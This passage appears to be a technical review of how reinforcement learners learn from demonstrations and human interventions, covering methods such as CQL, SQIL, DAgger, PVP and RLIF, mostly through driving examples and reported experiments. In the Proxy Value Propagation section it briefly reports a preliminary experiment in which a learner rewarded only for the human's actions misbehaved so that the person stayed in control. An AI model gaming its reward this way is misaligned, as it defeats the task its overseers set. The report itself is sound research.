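A learner that knows the rule can infer the gaps between the actions' values from their frequencies. The natural logarithms of 665/245 and 245/90 are both about 1.0, so the gap between the best and second-best actions is about 1.0, as is the gap between the second-best and the worst. If the last two actions swapped values, their frequencies would also swap, and the learner would detect the change.

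Chan and colleagues prove that such errors can greatly increase what a learner can infer. In the same two-action problems where a perfectly rational person reveals nothing, a softmax expert's choice probabilities identify the true reward function exactly. Skalse and colleagues show that, when $\eta$ is known, all reward functions that fit a softmax expert's policy have the same action gaps. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates this result alongside the much weaker one for optimal experts.

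A demonstrator's systematic errors can also help the learner identify the reward function. Chan and colleagues simulated drivers with four possible reward functions who planned three, five or seven steps ahead. The seven-step drivers merged between two other cars in much the same way under all four reward functions, so observing them provided only 0.004 of the 1.386 units of information needed to identify the correct one. The three-step drivers left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, but otherwise merged. Observing them provided 0.696 units, about half of what was needed.

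These errors can sometimes show which alternatives are worst, but the margin loss doesn't use that information. Suppose the learner minimises the average margin loss over the 1,000 softmax recordings, with a margin of 0.8 and no reward data. Recordings of the best action have zero loss as long as its value is at least 0.8 above every other action's. A recording of any other action has a loss of 0.8 plus the gap between its value and the best action's.

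With the true gaps of 1 and 2, the average loss is

$$0.245 \times 1.8 + 0.090 \times 2.8 \approx 0.69.$$

If the learner instead places both alternatives exactly 0.8 below the best action, the average loss is

$$(0.245 + 0.090) \times 1.6 \approx 0.54.$$

This is the minimum, so the second-best and worst actions are tied, although the expert chose the second-best nearly three times as often as the worst. The same tie occurs whenever the expert takes one action more than half the time. Cross-entropy would recover the correct gaps in this example, because it is lowest when the learner's softmax probabilities match the expert's frequencies.

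Even with a suitable loss, the most dangerous actions are the hardest to learn about. If the worst action were worth −10 instead of 0, this expert would choose it about once in 220,000 visits, and at −20, about once in 5 billion. In either case, a thousand recordings would almost certainly not include it. Guo and colleagues prove a related limit for bandits. In the worst case, the error in estimating an action's reward shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the expected number of times the demonstrator chooses it.

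Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, encountered the same difficulty with demonstrators who are still learning. They infer how much worse a demonstrator believes each action to be from the probability of choosing it. Once the demonstrator settles on one action, many beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour, so a small error in the estimated probabilities can cause a large error in the inferred gap. They therefore measure accuracy only on rounds where the demonstrator chose an action other than the favourite and both actions were reasonably likely. The inferred gaps also reflect the demonstrator's beliefs, which may be wrong.

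An expert's errors are useful to the learner only if they depend on the values of the actions. Guo and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who tries actions at random at first, then commits to the one that seems best. The random choices provide no information about the rewards. The noisy expert in Kim and colleagues' car experiments also acted at random half the time, so a learner could not have told from those errors which wrong actions were worst.

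A learner can also misinterpret the errors. If it uses the softmax model, it will infer that someone who tailgates out of habit considers tailgating nearly the best action. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating a systematically biased person as a softmax expert sometimes gave worse results than making no inference. The results were often much better when the learner assumed the right kind of bias, even without knowing its exact strength. But the learner can't determine which kind to assume from recordings alone.

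### Recordings can affect other states

A network trained on recordings of a driver braking behind one lorry will probably also brake behind lorries not in the recordings. The margin loss can therefore change Q-values in states the expert never visited. Demonstrations would be of little use without this generalisation.

The network generalises from the expert's preference for braking over every other action. If the consequences of steering left and accelerating were swapped whenever the car was behind a lorry, an optimal expert would still brake, and the recordings would be the same. The network's design also affects how widely it applies this preference. If the learner starts braking for a picture of a lorry on a billboard, the existing recordings may contain nothing to correct it.

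Skalse and colleagues state precisely the limit on what demonstrations can show about unvisited states. An optimal expert's demonstrations imply that leaving the expert's route is no better than staying on it. The rewards in unvisited states could still take almost any value, because a large penalty on the way there could outweigh a high reward on arrival.

A learner can infer more if it knows how states are related. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw, 2021) studies people who make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, and finds that greater uncertainty makes their preferences easier to identify. Suppose that braking always carries a penalty of 1, and driving on carries no penalty unless a pedestrian steps out. If a driver brakes whenever the chance of this is above 1% and drives on whenever it is lower, the driver's penalty for a collision must be about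 100. The learner can infer this even if the recordings contain no collisions, but it has to know the probabilities and the penalty for braking, and assume that the penalty for a collision is the same everywhere. The margin loss would not use this knowledge or this assumption.

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) presents the strongest case that safe demonstrations can identify bad behaviour. The learner knows how to score each path, but doesn't know which paths are unsafe. An optimal expert takes the best-scoring safe path, so any path to the same goal that scores better must break a safety constraint. The method samples these better-scoring paths and divides the space of possible situations into cells. It then looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes none on the expert's path and at least one on each sampled path. Comparing demonstrations of different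 tasks helps narrow down which cells are unsafe.

In the driving example, suppose the learner knows that accelerating costs 1, braking costs 2 and steering left costs 3. If an optimal expert brakes, accelerating must be unsafe, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it for its lower cost. The exchange proof no longer works, because making accelerating safe would change the expert's choice. Steering left costs more than braking, so the learner still cannot tell whether it is safe.

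This inference requires information that the recordings don't contain. The learner must know the cost function, how the car moves, the limits on its controls, and where each journey starts and ends. The expert must also be close to optimal. If the expert's path might cost up to 20% more than the best safe one, the learner can conclude that another path is unsafe only if the expert's path costs more than 1.2 times as much.

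Other researchers relax some of these requirements. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) combines demonstrations from several people who have different, unknown goals but follow the same safety rules. In its driving example, people prefer different routes but all keep their distance from other cars. The demonstrations don't have to be optimal, but the method assumes that the costs behind the safety rules are linear in a set of features. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to Maintain Safety Through Expert Demonstrations*, learn Q-values that combine task rewards with an assessment of how safe each state is. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* warns that there may be no clear way to infer negative demonstrations from positive ones.

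### The claim that survives

No number of demonstrations can show which undemonstrated action is harmless and which is disastrous if the expert always takes the best action, at least two alternatives remain, and the learner has no other information about rewards or consequences. An expert's errors or known rewards can sometimes provide this information, but the learner needs a suitable method and correct assumptions to use it. A margin loss with the same margin for every alternative is unsuitable because it ignores differences between the alternatives. In the softmax example, it ranked the second-best and worst actions equally, even though the demonstrations distinguished them.

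Even when a learner can infer that an action is poor, the expert has not given negative feedback on it. To point out a particular mistake, a teacher has to know what the learner did, but the expert recorded the demonstrations without responding to the learner's actions. The learner therefore has to discover the mistake by itself.

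## Lowering the value of everything that was not demonstrated

A learner that has to discover its own mistakes may have to crash before it learns what to avoid. To prevent this, several algorithms lower the Q-values of undemonstrated actions, or the values of states the expert never visited, without requiring the designer to know which of them are bad.

Suppose a lorry has stopped in the car's lane and the lane to the left is empty. The expert always brakes and waits, which is worth 3.0. Steering left would pass the lorry safely and is worth 6.0, while accelerating would hit it and is worth −20. The learner has tried neither and gives both a Q-value of 2.0. If the designer subtracts 1.5 from the Q-value of every undemonstrated action, both fall to 0.5.

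The two actions would also fall to 0.5 if steering left caused the crash and accelerating were safe. A passenger giving negative feedback would object only to the dangerous action. The default penalty is the same for both actions, so it reflects caution about the unknown rather than a judgement of either one.

### Lowering actions when the demonstrated action rises

Normalized Actor-Critic (NAC), the algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations*, is an alternative to the margin loss for keeping the Q-values of untried actions down. For a recorded action $a$, NAC moves the network's parameters against

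$$\big(\nabla Q(s,a) - \nabla V(s)\big)\big(Q(s,a) - \hat{Q}\big), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

The training target $\hat{Q}$ is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. $V(s)$ is a smooth version of the maximum Q-value, for a policy that chooses actions by softmax. Soft Q-learning, the method NAC modifies, has the same update without $\nabla V(s)$. Since $V(s)$ goes up when any Q-value in the state goes up, subtracting its gradient lowers the Q-values of the other actions as the recorded action's Q-value rises.

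The NAC formula is the cross-entropy update multiplied by the difference between the target and the current Q-value. In the original driving example, if the target for braking is 3.0, this difference is 1.0 and NAC changes all four Q-values exactly as cross-entropy did. (A second update adjusts the state's overall value. It moves all the actions in the same direction and can restore some of what the others lost.)

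Because of the multiplier, rewards can reverse the update that favors the expert's action. If braking had led to a penalty and its target were 1.0, the value of braking would fall and the values of the other three actions would rise. NAC can therefore learn that a recorded action was poor, but it still has no evidence about the other three, whose values rise or fall in proportion to their current probabilities.

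### Driving games with deliberately bad demonstrations

The tests of NAC used the racing game Torcs, where the learner sees a small greyscale image and chooses among nine combinations of steering and pedals. The reward favours speed along the lane and is −10 whenever the car takes damage. The main comparison used 300,000 steps recorded from a trained program, with ten runs of each method. NAC reached higher rewards than DQfD both after training on the recordings and after further driving.

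In the test with imperfect demonstrations, the program chose the action it rated worst in 30%, 50% or 80% of steps. It did this while driving, so each bad action also affected the situations that followed. NAC outperformed DQfD and pure imitation at all three levels. The results were published as learning curves without a table of scores, so the size of the advantage is hard to state exactly.

The rewards in the recordings must explain this result, because the learner could use them to see what happened after each bad action. Caution alone can't explain it. When 80% of the recorded actions are bad, a rule that lowers the value of every action missing from the recordings mostly favours bad actions.

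The researchers also recorded three non-expert players for three hours each. With these recordings, DQfD did better than NAC at first, but NAC soon overtook it. The researchers suggest that the margin loss became harmful because the driving was suboptimal. With only 30 minutes of recordings from the trained program, NAC performed about as well as the supervised methods.

### Lowering actions that are rare in the data

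Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is for learners that have a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything themselves. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the temporal-difference loss in every recorded state:

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big)$$

The first term lowers high Q-values, the second raises the Q-values of actions in the data $D$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of both. If a state has only one recorded action, the expression in brackets is the cross-entropy loss again.

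A simpler version of the penalty shows how far each Q-value falls. It pushes down actions as often as the learner's policy $\pi$ would choose them, and pushes them up as often as they appear in the data. An action then ends up below its training target by

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\pi_D(a\mid s)$ is the action's share of the recordings in that state. Suppose 90% of recordings brake and 10% steer left, the learner's policy chooses each half the time, and $\alpha$ is 1. Steering left ends up 4.0 below its target, while braking ends up 0.44 above. Under the learner's policy, the average is 1.78 too low.

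Kumar and colleagues prove that, with a large enough $\alpha$, this version gives a lower bound on the value of the learner's policy, even though it may overestimate the values of some individual actions. The learner is therefore unlikely to choose a policy because of an inflated estimate. But the reduction of 4.0 depends only on how often the learner steers left and how often the recordings show it, so it would be the same whether steering left caused a crash or was an excellent manoeuvre.

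Rewards still affect the targets, so a rare action with very good recorded results can keep a high Q-value. An action that never appears in the data has no target to counter the penalty, which keeps lowering its Q-value. The proofs exclude this case by assuming, for simplicity, that the data contain every action in each recorded state.

Kumar and colleagues tested CQL on human demonstrations of spinning a pen in a simulated robot hand. Pure imitation scored 34.4 on a normalised scale, and two versions of CQL scored 37.5 and 55.8. On a harder task with the same hand, moving a ball, every method scored close to zero. CQL's advantage was much larger for a walking robot when the data combined an expert's steps with those of a random policy, with CQL scoring 91.1 and imitation 0.7. As in the Torcs experiments, the data included rewards for bad actions as well as good ones.

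### Giving the learner's own steps a reward of zero

Soft Q imitation learning (SQIL; Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) needs no rewards from the environment. It gives every recorded expert step a reward of 1 and every step the learner takes a reward of 0. Each training batch contains equal numbers of each, and the learner fits its Q-values to these rewards with soft Q-learning.

The learner gets a zero for each of its own actions, even when it does exactly what the expert did, so a zero does not show that an action was wrong. As the learner improves, more of its data consists of correct actions labelled 0. The balanced batches keep the effective reward for copying the expert at or above 0.5, and Reddy and colleagues recommend stopping training once the loss has settled.

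SQIL can still rank the learner's actions by where they lead. Suppose the car has left the road. One action returns it to a state near the expert's route, worth 5.0, and another takes it further into a field, to a state worth 1.0. Both actions earn zero immediate reward, but with $\gamma = 0.9$ their targets are 4.5 and 0.9, so the learner prefers the first.

This matters when the learner starts somewhere unfamiliar. In a racing game, the expert's car always started parallel to the track, but Reddy and colleagues started the learner's car at 90 degrees to it. SQIL averaged a reward of 375, compared with 480 for the expert and −45 for pure imitation, under which the car tended to drive straight into the grass. From the normal starting position, SQIL and imitation earned about the same reward, 704 and 698.

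In a moon-landing game with an unfamiliar start, SQIL landed successfully 89% of the time, compared with 12% when it trained only on the demonstrations and 41% when it ignored the states its actions led to. The learner therefore learned from interaction how to return to familiar states, but it did not learn whether an unfamiliar route was better, because an excellent shortcut earns the same zero reward at every step as a bad one.

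### Lowering unfamiliar states instead of actions

Penalising unseen actions can prevent a learner from recovering from mistakes. A skilled driver seldom drifts out of the lane, so the recordings may never show anyone steering back. *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling* (Luo, Xu and Ma, 2019) argues that a learner should therefore penalise unseen states rather than unseen actions.

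Their algorithm, value iteration with negative sampling (VINS), estimates the value $V(s)$ of each state. It takes a demonstrated state $s$, adds random noise to get a nearby state $\tilde{s}$, and minimises

$$\big(V(s) - \lambda\|s-\tilde{s}\| - V(\tilde{s})\big)^2.$$

Here $\|s-\tilde{s}\|$ is the distance between the two states, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly value falls with distance. If the middle of the lane is worth 10 and $\lambda$ is 2 per metre, a car one metre to the side should be worth 8. The learner also trains a model that predicts the next state. It considers actions close to what imitation would choose and takes the one whose predicted next state has the highest value. A drifting car then steers back toward the middle, even though no recording shows that action.

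The position a metre to the left may be in an empty lane and the one a metre to the right in a ditch, but both get a value of 8. VINS also depends on the learner being able to recover, so Luo and colleagues exclude situations such as a robot falling off a cliff, where no action leads back.

Luo and colleagues tested VINS on simulated robot arms without letting the learner interact with the environment. With 100 demonstrations of picking up and placing an object, VINS succeeded 75.7% of the time, compared with 66.8% for pure imitation and 48.5% for VINS without negative sampling. With 200 demonstrations, its lead over imitation shrank to two percentage points. When they let the learner interact, they dropped negative sampling because the learner would then collect bad trajectories of its own.

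### SafeQIL's limit on unfamiliar states

SafeQIL keeps lowering the values of unfamiliar states while the learner interacts with the environment. Papadopoulos and Vouros designed it for tasks where the learner receives task rewards but no signal when it breaks a safety rule. A classifier estimates the probability $p(s)$ that a state came from the demonstrations. The lower this probability, the more the learner replaces the task reward with $\log p(s)$, which is −0.7 when $p(s)$ is 0.5 and −4.6 when it is 0.01.

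A second loss limits the Q-values in unfamiliar states. The learner looks up a similar demonstrated state and uses the target $\hat{Q}$ for the expert's action there as an upper limit:

$$\big(\max\{0,\; Q(s,a)-\hat{Q}\}\big)^2$$

If the limit is 6.0, a Q-value of 9.0 has a loss of 9 and a Q-value of 4.0 has a loss of 0. The same limit applies whichever action the learner took. The argument for the limit assumes that no policy can earn more than the expert from a demonstrated state, which rules out the improvements a learner might find elsewhere.

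Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks in which a robot must move around or handle objects without breaking safety rules. A person recorded 40 demonstrations of each task by keyboard without breaking a rule. The researchers trained each method three times and evaluated it over 40 episodes per run. Each cell below gives the average reward, then the average safety cost, where lower is better.

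| Task | SafeQIL | Rewards only | Imitation by classifier | Inferred safety rules | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 5.3 / 34 | 27.5 / 49 | 7.2 / 45 | 21.9 / 63 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 58.8 / 392 | 11.9 / 34 | 26.3 / 5 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | 19.5 / 299 | 0.1 / 98 | −14.1 / 35 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | 1.5 / 245 | 0.8 / 88 | −9.1 / 56 | 7.5 / 0 |

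SafeQIL had a lower safety cost than learning from rewards alone on every task, but it earned much less reward. In the goal task, the cost fell by 30% and the reward by 81%. The human earned more than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks with a safety cost of zero, so safety did not require such low rewards. The results also varied widely between runs. In the button task, the standard deviation of SafeQIL's cost was 73, slightly more than its average.

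The experiments give only weak support for the upper limit. Without it, the average cost in the goal task was slightly lower, at 29, but varied much more between runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros take this as evidence that the limit makes learning more consistent, though three runs are few for such a comparison. Removing the loss on demonstrated steps reduced the cost to 8, but the reward fell to −3.7, which suggests that the robot broke few rules because it avoided nearly everything, and so failed the task.

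More demonstrations generally made the results worse. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's driving style changed between recording sessions, so similar states came with conflicting actions.

### When caution is enough

In the lorry example, suppose the learner knows that an untried action is worth either 6.0 or −20 but not which. If the probability of a crash is $p$, trying it has an expected value of

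$$6(1-p) - 20p = 6 - 26p.$$

Braking is worth 3.0, so it is the better choice whenever $p$ is above about 12%. A default penalty on both actions is sensible if the learner faces this choice only once, or if its first crash would be unacceptable. The penalty leaves the learner 3.0 worse off when the untried action was steering left and 23 better off when it was accelerating.

The calculation changes if the learner will meet stopped lorries repeatedly and a crash is tolerable, as in a simulator. With a crash probability of 50%, trying the action once is worth −7 on average, which is 10 less than braking. But half the time the learner discovers a manoeuvre that gains 3.0 on every later visit, so the average gain is 1.5 per visit. Ignoring discounting, the expected gain exceeds the initial loss after seven further visits. A learner that never overrides the penalty would never get this gain.

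Whether experience can override the penalty depends on the algorithm. The NAC researchers built a small grid world with a short and a long path to the goal and demonstrated only the long one. NAC and DQfD learned the long path from the demonstrations. Once they could explore, NAC found the short path and DQfD did not, which the researchers attribute to DQfD's imitation loss. SQIL cannot reward a better route because it ignores the environment's rewards.

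CQL can't test an untried action, but it can combine good parts of different recordings. In a medium-sized simulated maze, CQL scored 61.2 by joining sections of suboptimal routes, while imitation scored zero. Underestimating values remains a problem for such methods. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses targets that span several recorded steps and reports that this reduces the underestimation.

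Better estimates from the same recordings would still not show which side of the lorry is clear. A passenger could see that at a glance, but none of these algorithms accepts that information as input.

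## Corrections given while the learner acts

An expert who watches the learner act can see the states it reaches, including those the expert never visited. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use this in a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. They first train a policy on the expert's recordings. The learner then acts with this policy, and the expert labels each state it visits with the action the expert would take there. The learner retrains on the new labels and all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats.

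DAgger is designed to keep small errors from accumulating. Suppose each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and an imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the expert's states. Over $T$ steps, its total cost can exceed the expert's by up to $T^2\epsilon$, because one mistake may lead it to states it wasn't trained on. If the learner instead errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states it visits itself, the excess is at most $uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert acts from then on. With $T = 100$, $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $u = 1$, the two limits are 10 and 0.1. Near the cliff edge that Ross and Bagnell later described, $u$ could be close to 100, and DAgger's guarantee would then be no better than the imitator's.

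Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space. Imitating more of the expert's laps did not help, because the laps were nearly identical and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 iterations of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the imitator often got stuck against one. DAgger's learner also got stuck, but the expert then labelled those states, which taught the learner to get free.

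A demonstration in a state the learner reached can show it how to recover from its own mistakes, but does not identify them. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes DAgger's expert as judging whether it agrees with the learner's action and, if not, what the learner should have done. But DAgger stores only the expert's action as the label for that state. The label would be the same whatever the learner did there, so it is not negative feedback. The learner could log its own actions and look for disagreements, but a disagreement might mean only that the expert prefers one of two equally good actions, such as taking the left of two identical toll booths.

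### Taking over the controls

Labelling every state is awkward for a person, who may have to give steering angles for a car they are not steering, for example. In a later variant, human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger), the expert watches and takes over when it seems necessary. HG-DAgger trains only on the expert's actions during these interventions, but the decision to intervene is also informative.

In the driving example, accelerating causes the crash, but an optimal expert's recordings would be the same if steering left caused it and accelerating were harmless. A correction can distinguish these two cases. If the learner starts to accelerate, the passenger takes over and brakes, whereas the passenger could have left the car alone if accelerating were harmless. An intervention can therefore be negative feedback, as long as the teacher is reacting to the learner's action and the learner records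 which action the teacher replaced.

### Proxy Value Propagation

*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), an algorithm first presented in 2023 that is built around the replaced action and uses no environment reward. While the learner acts undisturbed, PVP stores each step's state, action and next state in a "novice buffer". While a person holds down a button to take control, the environment receives only the person's action, $a_h$, and PVP stores each step in a "human buffer" together with the action $a_n$ that the learner would have taken.

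For each step in the human buffer, PVP adds this loss:

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2 + \big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2$$

The target is +1 for the person's action and −1 for the learner's. If the passenger brakes when the learner was about to accelerate, the target is +1 for braking and −1 for accelerating. The two steering actions have no target, because neither the person nor the learner chose them.

A temporal-difference loss without a reward then spreads these values over both buffers:

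$$\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a step that leads to a state where the person's action is worth 1 gets a target of 0.9, and the step before it gets 0.81. The −1 does not spread backwards like this because the target uses the highest value in the next state, which after an intervention is normally the person's +1. The −1 therefore affects only the replaced action in that state and, through the network's shared parameters, similar states.

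Temporal-difference learning cannot use a reward of −1 for the replaced action, because the learner never carried out that action and so there is no next state from which to calculate a target. Peng and colleagues could only have rewarded the person's actions with +1. In a preliminary experiment with this reward, the learner learned nothing useful, because it could get more reward by misbehaving so that the person stayed in control.

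Expanding the squares in the first loss gives the term $2\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)$, which resembles the penalty in conservative Q-learning, plus squared terms that keep the values from growing without limit. Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of actions because they are rare in the data, whereas PVP lowers an action's value because a person overrode it.

### Tests with human teachers

Peng and colleagues tested PVP in three driving simulators, one built on the game Grand Theft Auto V, and in a small grid world with rooms and doors. Their teachers were five college students with driving licences. The table shows results from one simulator, MetaDrive, which the students controlled by keyboard. Intervention weighted regression imitates the person's actions without suppressing the learner's. HACO is an earlier method by three of the same researchers. TD3 is a standard reinforcement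 learning algorithm, and here it learned from the environment's reward.

| Method | Steps under human control | Total steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 0.86 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 0.47 |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 0.14 |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 0.05 |
| Imitation of recordings | 30,000 | – | 0.07 |
| TD3 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0.70 |

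Training PVP took about an hour with a gamepad in MetaDrive and 16 minutes in Grand Theft Auto V. PVP's car crashed about 77 times during training in MetaDrive, compared with about 1,740 times for TD3. But in the tests afterwards, PVP averaged 0.90 crashes per episode, more than TD3's 0.47 or the human driver's 0.39. Success means only that the car reached its destination. The researchers ran the competing human-taught methods fewer times, so the figures for those methods are less certain.

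PVP had a smaller lead in a second simulator, CARLA, where its success rate was 0.73, compared with 0.60 for intervention weighted regression and 0.47 for HG-DAgger. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) extends the approach to two physical robots, which learned within 15 minutes to navigate safely and to follow a person.

Removing the temporal-difference loss reduced PVP's success rate in MetaDrive from 0.86 to 0.22. In CARLA, discarding the undisturbed steps reduced it from 0.73 to 0.33, and no longer drawing half of each batch from the human buffer had the same effect. Adding the environment's reward did not help in either simulator. Peng and colleagues did not test PVP without the −1 target, so these results do not show how much that target contributes. Comparing PVP with HG-DAgger, which has no such target, does not show this either, because HG-DAgger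 also has no Q-values and learns nothing from undisturbed steps.

### Removing the rejected action

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, provide a more direct test. Their teacher sees a prediction of where the car will be over the next ten steps, or one second, if it continues with its current action. When the teacher takes over, the method assumes that the teacher would prefer the same correction in each of the first $L$ predicted states. Each of these states supplies a pair of actions, the teacher's $a^+$ and the learner's $a^-$, for the loss

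$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(a^+\mid s)-\log\pi(a^-\mid s)\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The loss decreases as the policy makes the teacher's action more likely relative to the learner's. A second loss imitates the steps that the teacher drove.

With a trained program as the teacher in MetaDrive, the full method reached a success rate of 0.81 after 10,000 steps. When Cai and colleagues replaced every $a^-$ with a random action, the rate fell to 0.38. This is the cleanest comparison because it changes only the information about which action the teacher rejected. The success rate was 0.36 when the method imitated $a^+$ in the predicted states without $a^-$, and 0.42 when the pairs were dropped altogether. Knowing the rejected action clearly mattered here, although this was one task with an artificial teacher. That knowledge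 was not enough by itself, since the success rate was only 0.04 without the imitation loss.

With a human teacher, the method succeeded 76% of the time after 10,000 steps, compared with 46% for PVP, and it needed 2,900 steps of human control, compared with 4,900 for PVP. The best value of $L$ in MetaDrive was 4. Larger values cover more of the dangerous states ahead, but the correction is less likely to be right in the later ones. If the teacher steers left around a cone, steering left is probably still right 0.4 seconds later, but after a second it may steer the car into the barrier. Cai and colleagues assume that the teacher always knows the best correction.

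### Margin losses on corrections

*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) applies the margin loss to corrections and combines it with a proxy reward, which only roughly describes the task. A person watches a short segment of the learner's behaviour, picks one state and supplies a better action for it, or gives no correction if every action was good. The learner trains on these corrections with the margin loss until its greedy choices match a set share of them. It then trains on the proxy reward with temporal-difference losses while keeping the margin loss.

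The reward and the person can both be imperfect, and each can compensate for the other's errors. Jiang and colleagues report that on Atari games and simulated highway driving, their method followed human preferences better than competing methods and needed less data. They also report that the proxy reward helped the learner overcome imperfect corrections.

The margin loss uses only the corrective action, not the action it replaced. If the learner accelerates and the person supplies "brake", accelerating and steering left can still end up with equal Q-values, as they did with recorded demonstrations, even though the person objected only to accelerating. If the learner accelerated only to explore at random, and the Q-value of accelerating was already below braking's by more than the margin, the loss would not lower it.

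Jiang and colleagues also apply the margin loss in states where the person gave no correction, using the greedy action of the target network as a "pseudo-label". This means the person has to give fewer corrections, and it keeps the policy from changing abruptly. But the person can correct only one state in a segment, so a second mistake in that segment goes uncorrected, and the pseudo-label may then train the learner to repeat it. DQfD avoids this problem by never applying the margin loss to the learner's own steps. The researchers expect the pseudo-labels to become more accurate as training continues.

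### The intervention as a penalty

In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) train the learner on when the teacher intervenes rather than on what the teacher does. They argue that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. For example, a safety driver may slam on the brakes just before a collision, but a learner that copies this learns to brake at the last moment instead of avoiding the situation.

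Reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) gives the last step before an intervention a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. The learner carried out that step, so there is a next state and the −1 can serve as an ordinary reward. The learner then fits its Q-values with RLPD, which can pass the penalty back to earlier actions.

Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers whose skill and judgement they could vary separately. The teacher intervened with a probability of about 0.95 when its action's value under a reference Q-function exceeded that of the learner's action by more than a threshold $\delta$, and with a probability of about 0.05 otherwise. The table shows scores for a walking robot, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100.

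| Teacher's own score | RLIF | HG-DAgger | RLIF with random interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 110 | 109 | 54 | 107 |
| About 70 | 100 | 45 | 76 |
| About 20 | 103 | 12 | 19 |

RLIF did well even with a teacher who could barely walk, provided that the interventions came at the right moments. Timing alone does not explain this result, because every method also started with ten recordings of a good expert. The weakest teacher in these tests was also much better at judging when to intervene than at walking. When the researchers used worse reference Q-functions with that teacher, RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 and then to 34.

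The method also worked when a person supervised a real robot arm. After about 20 minutes, the arm fitted a peg into a tight hole in all 20 trials, and it learned to unfold a cloth with a 95% success rate.

### When the penalty falls on the wrong step

A teacher often intervenes some time after the mistake. Suppose a learner is driving a car toward a sharp bend. In state A, well before the bend, the learner makes the mistake of accelerating. In state B, the car is already going too fast and the learner eases off, which is the best action available there. In state C, in the bend, the learner is about to steer normally when the teacher takes over and brakes hard.

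| State | Learner's action | Direct target in PVP | Reward in RLIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerate | None | 0 |
| B | Ease off | None | −1 |
| C | Steer (replaced) | −1, and +1 for braking hard | Learner did not carry it out |

PVP penalises the steering and RLIF penalises easing off, but neither directly penalises accelerating in A.

RLIF can still find the mistake through experience. Suppose the learner keeps its Q-values in a table, starts them all at 0, sets each one equal to its target when updating it, and uses $\gamma = 0.9$. The only other action in B is to hold the speed, which also leads to an intervention. After the first drive, the Q-value is −1 for easing off and still 0 for holding the speed. The highest Q-value in B is therefore 0, so the Q-value of accelerating in A also stays at 0.

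If the learner accelerates in A again, it will now hold its speed in B, which is worse than what it did the first time. After the second intervention, both actions in B have a value of −1, and the value of accelerating in A falls to −0.9. Slowing down in A still has a value of 0, so the learner now prefers it. If B had ten actions that all led to an intervention, the learner would need ten interventions before it preferred slowing down in A, unless it generalised from one action to another.

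In PVP, the same drive raises the value of the mistake. Braking hard in C has a value of 1, so easing off in B gets 0.9 and accelerating in A gets 0.81. If slowing down in A leads to a route where the person never takes control, nothing raises its value above 0. A learner that stores its values in a table would then prefer to accelerate.

This follows from the two losses, but the experiments did not measure whether it happens in practice. Peng and colleagues advised their participants to drive the first one or two episodes themselves. If a participant slowed down in A during those episodes, slowing down would have a direct target of 1 and a higher value than accelerating. A network may also generalise from the person's careful driving elsewhere.

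Intervening earlier would avoid the problem. The display that Cai and colleagues use could warn the teacher while the car is still accelerating, but only if the trouble begins within the one second it predicts.

### Severity, taste and silence

PVP sets a target of −1 whether the learner was about to hit a wall or drift slightly out of its lane, and RLIF also uses −1 for both. In the model Luo and colleagues use, an intervention suggests that the learner's action was worse by more than $\delta$, but not how much worse.

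A teacher may intervene even when the learner's action is not poor. Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to intervene if they saw danger or a traffic violation, but also whenever they felt they would have acted differently. A teacher who always uses the left toll booth might take over as the car heads for the right one. PVP would then set a target of +1 for the teacher's action and −1 for the learner's, even though both are equally good. This is an error if the goal is to get through quickly, but not if the goal is to drive as that person would.

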